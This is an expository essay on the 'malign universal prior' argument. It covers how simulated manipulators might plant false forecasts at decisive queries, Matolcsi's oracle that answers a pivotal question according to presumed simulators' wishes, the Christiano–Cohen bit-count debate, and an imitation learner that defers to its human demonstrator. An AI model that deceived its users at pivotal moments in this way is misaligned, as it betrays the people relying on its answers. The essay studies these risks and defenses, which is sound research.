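| Data that identify the situation | About a megabyte | Up to 8 million | Yes, where the data concern the query |

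A user normally puts every query to the same machine, so the 20 to 30 bits for the machine don't help the manipulators distinguish a query about the sealed room from one about yesterday's weather. Only the 10 bits for importance do. If the manipulators lied about every decision that is important in Xu's sense, they would lie about 1,000 queries in a million and lose about 10,000 bits. They need roughly another 9 bits of evidence from the details of the particular query.

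The search also uses computing power that the inhabitants could have used for things they value, even though a Solomonoff predictor doesn't penalise a hypothesis for running slowly. Xu replies that they need to do most of the search only once, however many universes they hope to influence. Inhabitants of universes with much more computing power than ours might hardly notice the loss. The search would take far more computation if the use of the predictor depended on the exact details of history, because a rough simulation would then produce the wrong data. A user could exploit this by choosing the universal machine based on such details.

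A comment on Wyeth's post suggests a way to avoid most of the search. If the people who used the predictor later spread through their own universe, their descendants might still have a record of everything those people fed into it. The descendants would know from history which query was decisive, and they could copy the data from an archive. They would live under the same laws of physics that the honest hypothesis describes, so they couldn't gain an advantage from simpler laws. Instead, they would have to find an output rule that takes fewer bits to specify than the original sensor.

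Nobody has shown that a search of any kind would reach a given user. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that verbal arguments make it hard to tell how many universes with suitable inhabitants have programs below a certain length, and how many users of the universal prior those inhabitants could target. The reviewer called these the central questions and found no numerical estimate of either. If targets greatly outnumber capable manipulators, each group of manipulators must either ignore most decisive queries or divide its weight among them.

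### Clues in the data already supplied

The recording the users supply could provide the missing 9 bits. In Taylor's example, the honest hypothesis can forecast the colleague's text only if the recording shows that a person in a room is about to write it. The manipulators have the same recording, and the users can't remove this information without ruining the forecast they want.

The users have more freedom to conceal what they will do with the answer. The recording has to identify the colleague and the problem, but it needn't show the clinics waiting for instructions. The users could also make sealed rooms common in their queries. If 1,000 of the million ordinary queries concern people in sealed rooms, a sealed room provides only 10 bits, and the manipulators would have to find the rest in the question or its circumstances.

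The commenter on Wyeth's post who raised the possibility of an archive also suggested that a civilization that asks a predictor outright for the design of a safe superintelligence may reveal that it isn't very competent. Manipulators could target such civilizations because overpowering them would take fewer resources.

Xu estimates that the data before an important decision contain at least a megabyte of raw information about the situation, including that somebody is using the universal prior, that the decision is important, and that the prior is based on a particular universal machine. A megabyte is 8 million bits, so the manipulators would have 20 bits of evidence even if only one bit in 400,000 helped them tell the decisive query from the others.

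Xu also argues that once the predictor has seen the megabyte of data, only programs of at least a million bytes remain. Specifying an inhabited universe takes perhaps 10 to 1,000 of these bytes, which would leave almost the whole megabyte for specifying inhabitants who want to influence this decision.

This doesn't follow, because a short program can produce a long recording. A few lines of code can print a million digits of π. If a program for our universe and its output rule takes 10,000 bytes, it can generate a megabyte of camera pictures without getting longer. If the data really did require a million bytes, the honest hypothesis would have as much room as the manipulators'. Xu acknowledges that the estimate may have the reasoning backwards. The megabyte is a good reason to think that manipulators could recognise the query, but it doesn't show that they would have much weight when they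 did.

### Planets built to look like Earth

Building the anthropic update into the predictor could remove the manipulators' advantage. Taylor considers a "naturalized" predictor, which models itself as a physical device somewhere in the universe. It works out which devices of its kind have received the same data and what each of them receives next. The honest hypothesis no longer has to pick out a sensor from everything else in the universe, because the predictor's model of itself already specifies that it is a predictor.

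Aliens could exploit this by building more predictors. They would guess what data the humans are likely to supply, give those data to a large number of naturalized predictors, and follow them with a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system. If the aliens build 999 such predictors for every one that humans use, a predictor that assigns equal probability to being any of the 1,000 will give the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%.

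Taylor argues that the aliens could manipulate a predictor even if it can distinguish a real world from a simulated one, because they needn't simulate anything. They could use some of the many galaxies for "zoos", physical planets like those on which life evolves naturally. Tiny robots there would influence what the person in the sealed room writes. Then, on most planets that look like Earth, aliens would have chosen the text that arrives after a year.

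The message is a true forecast on a zoo planet but a false one on the original Earth. The aliens don't have to watch for the decisive query either, because they arrange the events that lead up to it. The hard part is reproducing the humans' data closely enough, since a predictor on Earth can rule out any zoo whose recording differs from its own, for example in the name of a city.

Random noise in the sensor doesn't help rule out zoo planets if the noise follows the same laws everywhere. A zoo planet is very unlikely to have the same noise as Earth, but so is any other natural planet with the same history. Requiring the noise to match therefore removes the same fraction of both kinds of planet and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Historical details that the aliens get wrong do lower the proportion of zoos.

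Taylor discusses giving each predictor a weight that depends on how much of the universe its users' decisions affect. A natural Earth could one day settle many galaxies, whereas the aliens would keep a zoo small. If each decision on the natural Earth mattered a million times as much as one in a zoo, the 999 zoos together would have about 0.1% of the total weight.

But somebody has to define importance before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the definition wrongly counts some empty region of space as valuable, the aliens can give their zoos access to that region and recover their influence using few resources. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the definition right, and reported that Christiano was too.

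A commenter on Taylor's post objected that nobody needs to define importance by hand. An agent that has the right goals and chooses its actions by their consequences will behave as if it were on the natural Earth, because its actions matter most there. But the commenter also noted that if the agent has to learn its goals by observing a human teacher, aliens who can falsify its predictions about the teacher can also falsify its goals.

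The same commenter proposed letting a predictor refer to its own source code with almost no increase in program length. The honest hypothesis could then identify the sensor as the place in the world where this code is running. That would give it much of the benefit of the anthropic update without adding any agents. The change would reduce the manipulators' advantage but wouldn't eliminate the manipulators, and the commenter expected them to make the same predictions as the honest hypothesis until some late moment.

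Taylor also doubts that a penalty on running time would exclude the zoos. A hypothesis can use reasoning about the chance that Earth is a zoo instead of simulating whole galaxies. This reasoning may be both short and fast, so the penalty may not favour a model of one person in one room. Another commenter asked how the hypothesis could predict what the aliens would make the person write without simulating the aliens. The post and its comments don't settle this.

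### What happens when no interference comes

Wei Dai applied the idea of physical copies to an ordinary Solomonoff predictor in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Suppose the manipulators' universe has the same laws of physics as ours but a different starting state. The honest hypothesis must specify the laws, our starting state and the location of our planet. The hypothesis that we live in a copy must specify the same laws, the other starting state and the location of the copy. The manipulators and their machinery add nothing to the length of the copy hypothesis, because the laws and starting state already produce them. Dai concluded that each copy has about as much weight as the original, so a trillion copies would together far outweigh it.

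According to a reply under Wyeth's post, a trillion copies don't have a trillion times the weight of one. A program that reads its data from a copy has to specify which copy. Picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so each copy has about 2^(−40) of the weight that a single copy would have had, and all of them together have the same weight as one. If so, building more copies doesn't help the manipulators, and they have to make copies that are easier to locate than the original planet.

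Taylor's naturalized predictor counts devices, so more zoos give the aliens more influence. A Solomonoff predictor instead counts the bits needed to find each device.

Wyeth's counting argument, discussed with Wentworth's objection, implies that a long run of moments without interference is evidence that none is coming. To estimate roughly how strong this evidence is, suppose the manipulators' chance of interfering at the *n*-th moment is proportional to 1/(*n*(log₂ *n*)²), which falls about as slowly as a simple rule of this kind can while the total stays finite. The weight of those who haven't yet interfered is then roughly proportional to 1/log₂ *n*, so it falls by a factor of three, or 1.6 bits, between the thousandth moment and the billionth.

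A billion uneventful moments would therefore be only weak evidence against manipulators who interfere on a chosen date, and could be even weaker evidence against manipulators who respond to events. If they plan to interfere only when someone asks for a year of a secluded person's thought, a century without such a request is no evidence against them.

Wyeth's argument is stronger when pivotal moments do occur. A hypothesis that gives a 50% chance of interference at each one loses 1 bit whenever one passes without interference, and 20 bits after twenty. A hypothesis that gives a 1% chance would lose only about 0.3 bits over the same twenty moments, but its manipulators would probably not have interfered at any of them.

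Dai suggests that the manipulators could avoid this loss by restarting their simulations, so that they would always have a fresh copy ready for the next pivotal moment. But if Wyeth is right that a hypothesis must also specify when the interference occurs, restarting lets the manipulators try again at later moments without giving those moments any extra weight.

### Foreseeing a predictor that no program can run

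The search for decisive queries seems to require something no program can do. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the general worry in 2024 that beings inside a program can't compute the universal prior, and developed it in two ways that bear on recognition.

The manipulators' simulation can end up containing itself. Suppose they simulate a world in which someone uses a computable substitute for the universal prior. This substitute runs many programs, including the manipulators' own, which contains another copy of the manipulators simulating the user, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it because it shares the computer with everything else in its world. By the time the simulated user reads what the manipulators wrote, the real manipulators finished writing it long ago and can't change it.

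A sensible user who can't wait forever would replace the universal prior with a substitute that favours fast programs. The substitute would give very little weight to the manipulators' program, which must simulate billions of years of history before producing its first prediction. The manipulators can affect the universal prior but can't simulate anyone who uses it, and they may have no influence over the faster methods used by the people they can simulate.

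In the discussion that followed, a defender of the argument compared the manipulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signs of competence the officials will trust, and where the other nine are weak, without creating copies of the government and the other experts. Similarly, a chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, but it plays well even if it assumes that the moves far ahead are random.

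This reply is more convincing about recognising a query than about the rest of the plan. To recognise the query, the manipulators need about 19 bits of evidence that it matters, which a rough idea of how civilizations behave might supply. But they also have to reproduce every detail of the recording that precedes the query, and they need some idea of which message would have the effect they want.

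Nostalgebraist answered that a small error in an approximation may have a large effect. Each layer of the simulation contains a cruder model of the layer below, and nobody has worked out whether the errors stay small or grow until the innermost model is useless. The defender thought it reasonable to start by treating the approximation as exact, but wasn't extremely confident that this assumption would hold.

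### A predictor that suspects it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi's 2024 version of the argument, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, avoids most of these difficulties by leaving the recognising to the predictor. It requires only a very intelligent oracle that honestly tries to predict what it will observe.

In Matolcsi's story, humanity is disputing territory with a neighbouring alien civilization. It asks the oracle whether its president would approve, in ten years, of how it handled the crisis, first if it goes to war and then if it gives in. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the aliens' demands are unjust, so war is more likely to earn the president's approval.

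But the oracle notices that this is a pivotal moment, and that civilizations elsewhere might simulate such moments to influence oracles like itself. This would take little computation, because they could simulate only the oracle and its observations. For each real crisis there might be millions of simulated ones. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation and tries to work out what the simulators want. It estimates that the neighbouring aliens' values are more common in the universe than human values. The simulators will therefore probably show it a satisfied president if humanity gives in and a dissatisfied one if humanity goes to war. It predicts accordingly, and humanity surrenders the territory.

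The false alarms that limited the manipulators rarely occur here. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one that faces such a crisis, but only one simulated oracle for every ten real ones asked about tomorrow's rain. The oracle then thinks it has about a 9% chance of being in a simulation when asked about rain, and more than a 99.9999% chance when asked about war. So it answers ordinary questions normally but gives a strange answer to the decisive one, without anyone having watched its data for clues.

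Humans might judge the chances differently. In the story, the treaty forces a farmer's family into bondage, and the farmer asks why anyone who wanted to influence an oracle would simulate a poor farmer in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. The farmer has direct evidence of a life that a simulation that used little computation would leave out, while the oracle has only the sentence it has just received.

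Matolcsi responds to the uncomputability problem by arguing that the simulators can live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. The oracle doesn't have to compute the universal prior. It only needs a reasonable guess about what kinds of civilization exist. This removes nostalgebraist's loop of nested predictors, but it makes the argument depend on how common the oracle estimates such simulations to be. If it estimated that they were rare, it would answer the question about the war in the ordinary way.

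Some readers doubted that the oracle could learn anything about the simulators' aims. One argued that civilizations with almost any values could have a reason to run such simulations, so being in one is no evidence for any particular values. Matolcsi agreed that the oracle's conclusion about the aliens was speculative, but expected a very intelligent system with enough computing power to learn at least a little about how values are distributed, and thought that a little would be enough. Simulators with different values might also all benefit if humanity handed power to an AI system tasked with working out what the likely simulators value and serving those values.

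Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking the oracle for a probability. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that uses little compute affects almost nothing. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real crisis, but the real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one. The probability that the crisis is real is about one in a million. But weighted by importance, the real crisis counts for a billion and the simulations together for a million. The real crisis then has 99.9% of the total weight, so an adviser who used these weights would recommend war.

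One commenter proposed building this into the oracle by making it care only about giving accurate answers to its makers in the real universe, not in simulations. Like Taylor's weighting of natural Earths over zoos, the proposal requires a way to compare the importance of different worlds. Simulators who could make a small world look large to the oracle would regain their influence over its answer.

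## A Turing machine whose inhabitants cannot see its output

Manipulators who recognize the decisive query still have to make their program output a false answer. In 2021 Michael Cohen, who co-designed the mentored agent Mentee, replied to Christiano that manipulators couldn't do this on purpose, because they wouldn't know which of their actions the program turns into predictions. Christiano responded, and the two eventually narrowed their disagreement to the lengths of two kinds of program.

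### A tape that nothing in the simulated world can read

Cohen described the universal prior using a Turing machine with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and several work tapes that it can read and write. At each step, the machine looks up its internal state and the symbols it is reading in a table of instructions, which determines what it writes, how it moves along each tape, and which state it enters next.

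If the bits on the input tape come from coin flips, each machine prints some strings more often than others. Cohen's version of the universal prior gives more weight to machines with fewer internal states, and equal weight to machines with the same number of states.

A simulated world and its inhabitants exist on the work tapes, while the predictor's user sees only the output tape. The machine never reads its output tape, so nothing it prints can affect the simulated world. The inhabitants could discover every law of their physics and still not know whether the machine prints a copy of one work tape, a bit after each rare event, or nothing.

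In Christiano's 2016 argument, the inhabitants look for places that a simple output rule would read and put their predictions there. Cohen objected that no place on the work tapes stands out as one the rule would read, because the output instructions are independent of the machine's other instructions. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an otherwise identical machine that prints a 0 there is equally likely. Inhabitants who wanted the next bit to be a 1 would then have no reason to prefer one action to another.

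### Eighty instructions with three options each

Cohen's example is a machine with ten internal states, one input tape and two work tapes, each with two possible symbols. The machine reads three symbols at a time, in 2^3 = 8 possible combinations, so it can be in 10 × 8 = 80 situations. In each situation, it has three equally likely options for the output tape: print a 0, print a 1, or do nothing. This gives 3^80 possible output rules, or about 1.5 × 10^38. Since log₂(3^80) is about 127, the inhabitants face about 127 bits of uncertainty.

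Suppose the inhabitants know everything about the machine except the rule for what it prints. They may have found that state 7 organizes most of the large-scale structure of their world, but they still can't tell whether the machine prints anything in that state. In Cohen's view, inhabitants who build a huge beacon to send a message are assuming that whatever matters most in their world also matters for the output. However intelligent they are, they have only a 1 in 3^80 chance of guessing the whole rule correctly.

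### Why they might leave their world alone

The inhabitants may believe that they exist because someone is running many machines to predict some data and stops any machine whose output doesn't match. If they are right, their own machine's output must have matched the data so far, and the data must come from a world that contains computers.

Cohen thought that people who believed this would be very reluctant to interfere, because their world was already producing the right output without their help and a false prediction would end the simulation. A group that wanted to keep their world running would win far more support than one that wanted to sacrifice it for a chance to mislead strangers. Cohen later guessed that of every 32 civilizations that tried to influence their output, 31 would be trying to survive and only one would plan to lie, which reduces the manipulators' weight by 5 bits.

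Cohen also doubted that the inhabitants could confine their efforts to a few unimportant places. If the output came from a simple region of their world, a simpler machine could probably have printed the same bits. The inhabitants of a machine with a high posterior weight should therefore expect the output to reflect the most complex features of their society. Their best option would be to make their whole world develop in the way they wanted outsiders to expect. For instance, they might try to show that virtue is rewarded or that nuclear waste is easy to store cheaply. If only one inhabitant in 1,000 cared about this, the rest probably wouldn't let that person reshape society.

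This reasoning works for a region the inhabitants leave alone, but not for one they have taken over. If they use a simple location to send a camera's recording, the location's output becomes as complex as the recording, and a machine that simulated only the location's natural behavior would not print the recording.

Christiano rejected the idea that lying would be suicidal. In Christiano's scenario, somebody only reasons about what the universal prior would predict, without running the machines, so there is no simulation to switch off. Christiano also assumed that the manipulators' output hasn't begun yet, just as the honest hypothesis prints nothing until someone builds the camera. In an earlier discussion, a commenter had suggested that a short program could arrange this with an output rule that checks one place and starts reading only after a short pattern appears there that would almost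 never occur naturally. The inhabitants could then plan for as long as they liked before producing the pattern.

But if nobody runs the program, its inhabitants can affect a prediction only when someone reasoning about them correctly anticipates their decisions. Christiano acknowledged that many people might reject the argument at this step. If few agents would act for such indirect influence, the manipulators have less weight, and if none would, the argument fails. The argument is stronger if the person reasoning about the prior simulates the early history of some civilizations to see whether they commit to this plan. Their commitment would then causally affect the prediction.

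### Channels that a civilization could control

Christiano told a story from the inhabitants' point of view to explain what they would do. They spread through their universe and discover that a Turing machine with only 22 states could produce all of their physics. They have also studied enough civilizations to estimate that perhaps one in a million would define simplicity in terms of Turing machines. This makes them suspect that they exist within somebody's reasoning about a universal prior. They spend a tiny fraction of their resources, still a billion billion years of work, on finding out how to influence that person.

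The inhabitants can't discover the true output rule, and they never learn whether their efforts succeed. But they can list the simplest rules that would extract a coherent message from their universe, and ignore those they can't control. They then send their data through as many of the remaining channels as they can. They could encode it in unusually energetic particle collisions, arrange clumps of matter the size of stars, or build enormous numbers of cameras. Putting the message in a larger share of the interesting objects makes it more likely that a rule that picks one at random will find it.

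The honest hypothesis also needs an unlikely output rule. Christiano pointed out that none of the rules in an example like Cohen's would read the pixels of a camera. To do that, a program needs many extra states to find one device on one planet and interpret, say, the magnetization of a moving hard drive. Most ways of adding such states produce garbage rather than the camera's data or the manipulators' output, so only the relative sizes of those two useful fractions matter.

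Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a fraction 2^(−1000) of all possible output rules read one camera, while 2^(−600) read the most energetic events in the universe. Manipulators who control those events then have a 400-bit advantage. They must also choose which data to send. If there are 2^100 important streams, as in the camera example, this choice reduces their advantage by 100 bits, to 300.

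They can therefore be wrong about the output rule in nearly all the programs that contain them, as long as they are right in a larger fraction than the fraction that happens to read the user's camera. Christiano mentioned in the camera's favour that it appears earlier in history and that its world contains fewer other interesting things for an output rule to pick out. He thought both effects were small, but neither side tried to calculate them.

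### What happens when the guess is wrong

Christiano also answered Cohen's point about the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the user's data so far are 010011, and the manipulators want the user to expect a 1 next. They send 0100111, using photons of one frequency for each 1 and another frequency for each 0. If the output rule reads the frequencies the other way round, the program prints 1011000. Its first bit is wrong, so the program loses its weight at once and has no influence on the seventh bit.

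The inhabitants never find out whether they guessed the code correctly, but by the time the decisive query arrives, the data have eliminated the programs in which they guessed wrong, so a wrong guess doesn't turn the intended lie into its opposite. Not knowing which frequency means 1 halves the inhabitants' weight, but Christiano noted that the honest hypothesis also loses half its weight, because its output rule could be reversed.

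Cohen kept pressing the point but eventually conceded that if the inhabitants write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, the output is more likely to contain that string, because the output probably has a short description in terms of their world. Cohen withdrew the suggestion that they were completely ignorant of their output, but still thought their control over it would be very weak and imprecise.

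Christiano's argument is stronger on this point. The manipulators don't need to see their output to lie on purpose, because they can send an entire message, including the true data that precede the lie. Their ignorance does reduce the share of programs in which the message reaches the output. The objection is therefore about how much weight the manipulators have, and 127 bits would be a serious handicap only if the honest hypothesis could locate its output with fewer bits.

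### Acting with a probability of 1%

As in the camera example, the manipulators could act with a probability of only 1%. This would save nearly all the resources, but they would lose about 7 bits of weight. Christiano doubted that they would accept even that loss, but used the figure to show how few resources an attempt could take.

Cohen objected that the argument relied on chance wherever rational agents would have no good reason to act as it required. In the argument, the inhabitants pick an output rule at random and act as if they were sure of it, and they have a 1% chance of devoting themselves to something that makes up only 1% of what they care about. But a sensible person choosing between a certain reward of 0.9 and a gamble that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability doesn't flip a coin, decide that the gamble will yield 1, and take it. Each such departure from reason might take only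 a few bits, but if the argument needs one at every step, the inhabitants' aims no longer explain what they do.

Christiano replied that inhabitants who understand their situation well can do better than guessing at random by concentrating on the best channels. Since random guessing is one of their possible strategies, their best strategy must give them at least as much influence for the same resources.

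The manipulators must still decide whether to take part, and they could do so by flipping a biased coin. Cohen compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%. The average price is $1, but the buyer gets the shoes only one time in 100, so the bargain is no better. Christiano answered that the predictor averages over the possible outcomes of the coin flip, so acting rarely only reduces the manipulators' weight, and those with a large lead can lose some weight and stay ahead.

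| Manipulators' lead if they always act | Their share of the weight if they always act | Their share if they act with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0 bits | 50% | 1% |
| −10 bits | 0.1% | 0.001% |

With a 10-bit lead, they keep about nine-tenths of the influence while giving up only a hundredth as much. If they start 10 bits behind, their influence and what they give up both fall to a hundredth, as with the shoes. Randomizing is therefore a good strategy for manipulators who already have a large lead, but it can't be used to show that they have one. It also works only if the person reasoning about them takes the coin flip into account, for example because they committed to it early enough.

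### Picking out important data without any agents

Cohen's other main objection concerned the program without agents from the camera example, which samples directly from the data behind important decisions. Christiano expected this program to be long because it must describe the universal prior, but Cohen thought the manipulators' program would have much the same problem. Advanced life can exist only in a universe that supports general computation, so simple worlds that produce useful computations should be at least as common as simple worlds that produce life.

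Cohen's draft *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* returns to this dispute while defending AI systems that learn to imitate people. Cohen argues that the manipulators must single out the camera's data too, so the bits this takes count equally against both sides. If they sample from some distribution over exploitable worlds, a program that does the sampling without them should be simpler. They could save bits by targeting fewer worlds, but then ours would probably not be among them. Cohen's example in the original exchange was a target list short enough to save 7 bits, which would omit any given world with about 99% probability.

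The bits needed to pick out the data cancel when one compares the manipulators with a program that samples important data directly, but not when the honest hypothesis has to specify the camera's location among all the places in the universe. In the camera example, that took 300 bits, while choosing among the important streams took only 100. Christiano had granted in an earlier discussion that a realistic honest hypothesis would probably select important data too. But it would need code to specify what "important" means, whereas the manipulators can work that out.

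Another commenter had argued that if predicting some data is useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that this reason should give a short way to find the data. Christiano disagreed, arguing that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler to specify than any other place on Earth, only more important. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, concentrating on those strings saves about 50 bits. A program that specifies the data directly would also need some way to save those bits.

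### Cohen's estimates and the end of the exchange

Cohen eventually estimated a range for how many bits each part of the manipulators' program would take. Cohen thought that after another hour of thinking, the best guess for each part had a 50% chance of falling within its range.

| What the program has to provide | Range in bits | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with aims evolve | 10–50 | 18 |
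| The output has not yet begun | 10–30 | 18 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to send data behind important decisions | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to lie at some point | 1–12 | 5 |
| **Total for the manipulators** | | **96** |
| **A program that samples important data directly** | 18–100 | **30** |

On these figures, the manipulators start 66 bits behind and have no chance of noticeably changing a forecast. Christiano questioned several entries. The two decisions together account for 20 bits, which means only about one civilization in a million would try to deceive a predictor's user. Christiano found that fraction surprisingly low but not completely indefensible.

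A larger disagreement concerned the first three rows, which total 76 bits. Christiano thought that Cohen was comparing a program that waits for life to evolve in one world with a program that can search many worlds for what it wants. The manipulators could also benefit from a program that searches many worlds for some easily described pattern that a civilization might create deliberately, such as the most frequently repeated sequence or the most energetic experiment. Such a search might also find mainly civilizations that want to send a message, so specifying their decision to send one would take far fewer bits.

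Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits and lowered the guess for controlling the output from 40 to 25. But the search would also need rules for combining several messages, or choosing between them, and for turning physical patterns into bits. Cohen's first impression was that a search for deliberate messages and a search for important data would differ in length by only about 8 to 15 bits. Cohen asked Christiano why the search for deliberate messages should be so much simpler, and the exchange ended without an answer.

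By then, Christiano and Cohen disagreed about which of two lengths was smaller. The first is the length of the shortest program that reads out something a civilization can control, plus the bits needed to specify that the civilization wants to deceive someone. The second is the length of the shortest program that picks out the data behind important predictions. Christiano expected the first to be clearly smaller, which would favor the manipulators, while Cohen expected it to be larger.

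Small changes in the estimates could reverse the result. Suppose the search for deliberate messages is 15 bits shorter. If one civilization in a million attempts the deception, the manipulators lose 20 bits, which leaves them 5 bits behind with about 3% of the weight. If one in 1,000 attempts it, they lose only 10 bits, which leaves them 5 bits ahead with about 97% of the weight.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives a reason to doubt that the manipulators could have a very large lead. Their universe must produce intelligent life from simple laws, so a description of that universe already provides a short description of what intelligence is. A program without manipulators could use the same description to look for decision-makers in our world. It would need extra code to turn the example into a search, and the length of that code would limit the manipulators'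 lead. Nobody has estimated this length, and in the camera example, every 10 bits of lead were enough for one lie to succeed almost completely.

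## An imitator that asks its human when hypotheses disagree

Christiano and Cohen never settled whether manipulators would start with more weight than the honest hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that could be safe even if they did. It imitates a person, the demonstrator, and lets the demonstrator decide when its leading hypotheses disagree about what the demonstrator would do.

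Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next, given any history of actions and observations. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the learner could start again after a failure, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so in their setting a single mistake may be permanent.

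### Taking the lowest probability

At each step, the imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps a set of plausible ones. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is very small.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability. Only the demonstrator's choices change the hypotheses' weights.

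Suppose a geologist has been judging whether sites are safe for nuclear waste, and an imitator takes over the job. The imitator's set of hypotheses contains one honest hypothesis and one from the manipulators.

| Site | Honest hypothesis: "safe" / "unsafe" | Manipulators: "safe" / "unsafe" | Imitator says "safe" | Imitator says "unsafe" | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10% / 90% | 10% / 90% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
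| Northern | 1% / 99% | 99% / 1% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Doubtful | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The manipulators' lead doesn't appear in the table because it makes no difference while both hypotheses are in the set. If α is 2^(−30), an honest hypothesis 20 bits behind is still in the set and limits what the imitator can say. When the geologist calls the northern site unsafe, the manipulators lose 6.6 bits.

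The imitator never gives an answer with a higher probability than the honest hypothesis does, so it can't give one that the geologist would certainly reject. If *q* is the chance that the imitator asks the geologist, the total probability of any answer, including the times when the geologist decides, is at most (1 + *q*) times what it would be if the geologist always decided. Since *q* is at most 1, a lie can at most double an answer's probability.

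Manipulators can still make answers they dislike less likely. For the doubtful site, they raise the chance that the final answer is "safe" from 50% to 55%. Giving "unsafe" no probability at all would raise it to 75%, but there would be a 25% chance that the imitator asks and the geologist says "unsafe", in which case the manipulators would lose all their weight.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main assumption is that one hypothesis describes the demonstrator exactly. The demonstrator may choose at random, and the environment can be of any kind. If the hypotheses are programs with a suitable limit on their running time, a computer could in principle run the imitator.

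Cohen and colleagues prove that if the correct hypothesis has prior weight *w*, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. The reason is that the reciprocal of its posterior weight starts at 1/*w* and never rises on average, because no rival predicts the demonstrator better on average than the correct hypothesis. A positive quantity that never rises on average has a chance of at most α/*w* of ever climbing from 1/*w* to 1/α. Until the reciprocal reaches 1/α, the correct hypothesis has more than α of the total weight and belongs to the set. If *w* is 2^(−20) and α is 2^(−30), the chance of ever losing it is at most 1 in 1,024.

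Another theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If *q*ₜ is the chance of asking at step *t*, and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ *q*ₜ³] ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/*w* + 12).

The left side is the expected sum over all time. Since it is finite, the chance of asking shrinks towards zero, although the imitator may keep asking occasionally forever. But with two actions and the values above, the upper limit on the sum is about 6 × 10^34. Because α has to be smaller than *w*, this limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/*w*, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

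Their toy example needs far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop suiting them. The imitator has 531,441 models of the agent and uses an α of 10^(−14). In 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request, it asked the agent about 487 times on average over 20 runs, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. However, none of these models contained anyone trying to deceive.

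The last theorem concerns long sequences of decisions, over which the small increases in probability can multiply. If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the environment treats their actions alike. This limit is also very loose. With the same numbers as before, it constrains the imitator only if the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below about e^(−400 billion).

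### Why waiting doesn't help the manipulators

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that introduced this work, Cohen described the imitator's questions as rare but well timed. If the manipulators predict accurately for a million decisions, the imitator doesn't need to ask because the hypotheses agree. It asks as soon as a lie from the manipulators makes the hypotheses disagree.

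The user therefore doesn't have to know which query is decisive, or hide it. Christiano's reply to Wentworth required some important decisions to get no feedback, but here a lie prompts the imitator to get feedback before anyone acts. Even manipulators who recognize the decisive query perfectly gain almost nothing by lying about it, whereas random scoring would usually have missed the same lie.

The protection covers only what the demonstrator would say. If the geologist wrongly believes that the northern site is safe, the imitator will also say it is safe. Nobody needs to wait 10,000 years to check the imitator's answer, because it only has to match the geologist's opinion.

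### A case that requires asking every time

Christiano first asked how the number of questions depends on the weight of the correct hypothesis. Suppose there are *N* decisions and *N* equally likely hypotheses, one of which is correct. On one decision, which the user can't identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The table shows the case *N* = 4, where A is the right action and B the wrong one.

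| Decision | Correct hypothesis | Bad hypothesis 1 | Bad hypothesis 2 | Bad hypothesis 3 | Is the majority right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | Yes |
| 3 | A | B | B | B | No |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | Yes |

Until the human is asked, every decision looks the same, with one hypothesis disagreeing with three others. A user who follows the majority causes a catastrophe on the third decision, despite getting three others right. A user who dismisses any lone dissenting hypothesis makes the same mistake. Christiano concluded that the user must ask the human every time.

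Cohen accepted the conclusion but pointed out that the decisions aren't quite alike, since each answer removes some of the bad hypotheses. In the table, the first two answers eliminate bad hypotheses 1 and 2, and the third eliminates the last one, so the fourth decision needs no question. In general, the user may have to ask *N* − 1 times. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/*w*, whereas the usual limit on a Solomonoff predictor's total error grows only with log(1/*w*). Christiano considered models of a person that are a trillion bits long, for which 1/*w* could be 2 to the power of a trillion.

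### Kosoy's count of the questions

Kosoy replied with an algorithm for which the size of 1/*w* alone doesn't matter. In the simplest version, there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The user must know an upper limit, *e*, on the total prior weight of the manipulators' hypotheses and a lower limit, *d*, on the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. The user can then discard every hypothesis with less weight than *d* at the start.

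At each decision, the algorithm adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and, separately, of those that predict 1. If only one action has any support, or one leads by more than *e*, the algorithm takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the human and discards every hypothesis that predicted the wrong action.

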